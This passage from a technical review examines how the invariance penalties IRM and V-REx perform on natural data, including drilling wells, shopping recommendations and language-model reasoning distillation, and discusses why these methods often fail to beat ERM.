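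The paper gives concrete reasons to expect uneven noise. Surface and drill-bit measurements are offset by a delay that varies over time. Sudden jumps in speed sometimes produce a high severity label when there is no stick-slip. Vibrations can also die out before they reach the surface, which happens more often in wells with a horizontal section. All six training wells have one, while two of the three test wells are vertical. Yahia and colleagues illustrate each problem with an example but do not estimate how common it is in each well.

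Under IRM's theory, label noise that averages out would do no harm here, because the target is a number. The lost vibrations are more serious because they change what a quiet surface reading implies about the drill bit, so the average severity for a given reading differs between wells.

### Shopping data

Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied V-REx in *RMBRec*, which aims to recommend products that a customer will buy, using records of views and additions to the shopping cart as well as purchases. Each type of action is an environment. The paper describes views as noisy and purchases as reliable, which is a reason to expect the irreducible error to differ between environments.

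The table shows how often the next purchase was among the top ten recommendations, in percent, on data from three online shops.

| Version | Taobao | TMall | Beibei |
|---|---|---|---|
| No invariance penalty | 13.2 | 13.6 | 8.7 |
| IRMv1 | 13.9 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| IRM-style penalty, trainable classifier | 14.6 | 14.1 | 9.1 |
| V-REx | 14.6 | 15.5 | 9.2 |
| V-REx without cart data | 10.2 | 19.0 | 5.7 |

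The names in the table differ from those in the paper by Cai and colleagues. They call the version with a classifier fixed at 1 "IRM-V2", while Arjovsky and colleagues call it IRMv1. Cai and colleagues write that every version beat the model without a penalty, but their IRM-V2 did not do so on TMall.

V-REx improved the recommendations in all three shops. This does not contradict the theory, because the test contains later purchases by the same customers and no new environment. The environments also have different targets, such as views and purchases. The penalty may help by balancing these related tasks, which doesn't require an invariant predictor or even noise.

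On TMall, in the last row, discarding the cart data helped more than the penalty did, which can happen when one environment is much less informative than the others. Cai and colleagues point to the low share of purchases that also involved the cart, 0.12%, as a sign that cart data there carries little information about purchases.

However, that figure mostly reflects how rarely TMall customers in this dataset used the cart. They made 287,158 purchases but only 1,996 cart additions, so the share could not have exceeded 0.7%. A share of 0.12% is about 345 purchases, which means that roughly 17% of cart additions match a purchase, compared with 13% of views. By this measure, cart additions are no less reliable than views. A more likely problem is that the model gives every type of action equal weight, both in the variance penalty and when it combines what it has learned, so fewer than 2,000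 cart additions count as much as 1.8 million views.

### Reasoning in language models

The largest model in these recent tests is LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 language model with seven billion parameters. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained it on worked solutions from a stronger model, GPT-4.5, a method called distillation. They wanted it to learn the logic of a problem regardless of its subject, so they had GPT-4.5 rewrite each problem in four settings: mathematics, medicine, law and science. These settings are constructed environments that share the same logical structure.

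The paper's own method compares the gradients from the four versions and shrinks the update to any parameter on which the gradients disagree. The table gives percentage accuracy on problems from unfamiliar subjects for three of the four benchmarks. Rows marked "variant" are simplified versions of the method.

| Training | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.1 | 61.2 | 70.3 |
| IRM | 69.1 | 64.3 | 72.7 |
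| V-REx | 69.8 | 64.9 | 73.1 |
| Variant: one subject | 65.8 | 61.9 | 70.9 |
| Variant: four subjects, plain averaging | 75.1 | 70.4 | 78.4 |
| Full method | 79.4 | 74.8 | 82.1 |

IRM and V-REx beat ERM by 2.4 to 4.7 points across the benchmarks. But the variant that averages the gradients from the four subjects, with no invariance penalty, beats both by more than five points. This variant is essentially ERM on more varied data. The ERM baseline scores about the same as the variant trained on one subject, which suggests that the baseline was not trained on such varied data.

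The comparison does not show that the penalties helped. If IRM and V-REx trained on the same four versions of each problem, they did worse than plain averaging would have. If they trained on other data, their lead over ERM is little evidence of what they would add to the four-subject data. Several of the simplified variants also lose almost exactly the same number of points on all three benchmarks, which is odd because accuracy varied by about half a point between runs.

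Noise probably differs between the four versions here too. The model learns to predict the solution word by word, and the wording of a legal argument is presumably harder to predict than that of an algebraic derivation. V-REx would penalise the resulting difference in loss, which would favour fitting the algebra less well. Cheng and colleagues checked that the four versions shared a logical structure, but that does not make their wording equally predictable.

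### Explaining the null results

Researchers have proposed at least four reasons why IRM and V-REx fail to beat ERM on natural data: poor model selection, too few environments, strong pre-trained features, and violated assumptions. These experiments can test some of them.

Model selection matters on Colored MNIST. Both DomainBed comparisons used the same methods and data, but IRM and V-REx went from 52% to about 67% when the validation data changed. Selection explains much less on photographs, where access to the test environment gave neither penalty a consistent advantage. Model selection is still a practical obstacle everywhere. Choosing models by their calibration in the training environments needs no data from the test environment, but Wald and colleagues' evidence for this approach also came from Colored MNIST.

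Having too few environments plausibly explains the DomainBed results, since most of its datasets leave only three for training. Two were enough in the text experiments because each planted cue could vary in only one way. The mood data provide a partial test, because training on two years instead of one roughly doubles the number of participants, from about 100 to 200. IRM stayed at 0.540 and V-REx went from 0.537 to 0.538, while XGBoost, which ignores the environments, rose from 0.531 to 0.546. A shortage of environments therefore seems unlikely to be the main problem there. Even 200 students may differ in too few relevant ways, or the signal may be too weak for the extra environments to matter.

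Knowing that features are pre-trained is not enough to predict whether the penalties will help. With DistilBERT's features, ERM's accuracy fell as low as 12% when the planted words' association with the labels reversed, while IRM still worked with the features fixed. On DomainBed's photographs, the penalties gave no benefit with fixed features. None of these experiments varied the strength of the pre-trained model while keeping the data and the shift the same, so they leave open whether a much stronger model would give ERM good enough features to make the penalties unnecessary.

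The successes differ most clearly from the failures in that the experimenters knew what the spurious feature was. They varied its reliability in training, kept the rest of the problem stable, and reversed its correlation with the label at test. The results of Dranker and colleagues, who changed the environments but not the task, are consistent with this. Natural environments may differ in every respect except the one that matters at test, or no predictor may be optimal in all of them. Either problem would violate the assumptions of both methods, but a null result alone does not show which assumption failed.

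Uneven noise, for example, is plausible for the doodles, the students, the wells and the shopping data, but none of the results above includes an estimate of the irreducible error in each natural environment. Training loss doesn't measure that error, because a high loss could also come from a poor fit. Neither does the share of purchases that involved a cart, which depends on how often people use carts.

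Having several people label each image independently would give at least a rough estimate of label noise. If they disagreed on 5% of the photographs and 25% of the doodles, V-REx's assumption of equal noise across domains would be in serious doubt for that dataset. One could then even out the noise, for example by removing ambiguous doodles, and check whether V-REx improved relative to ERM. Without such a test, the evidence that uneven noise harms V-REx comes from algebra, simulations and datasets with artificial noise.
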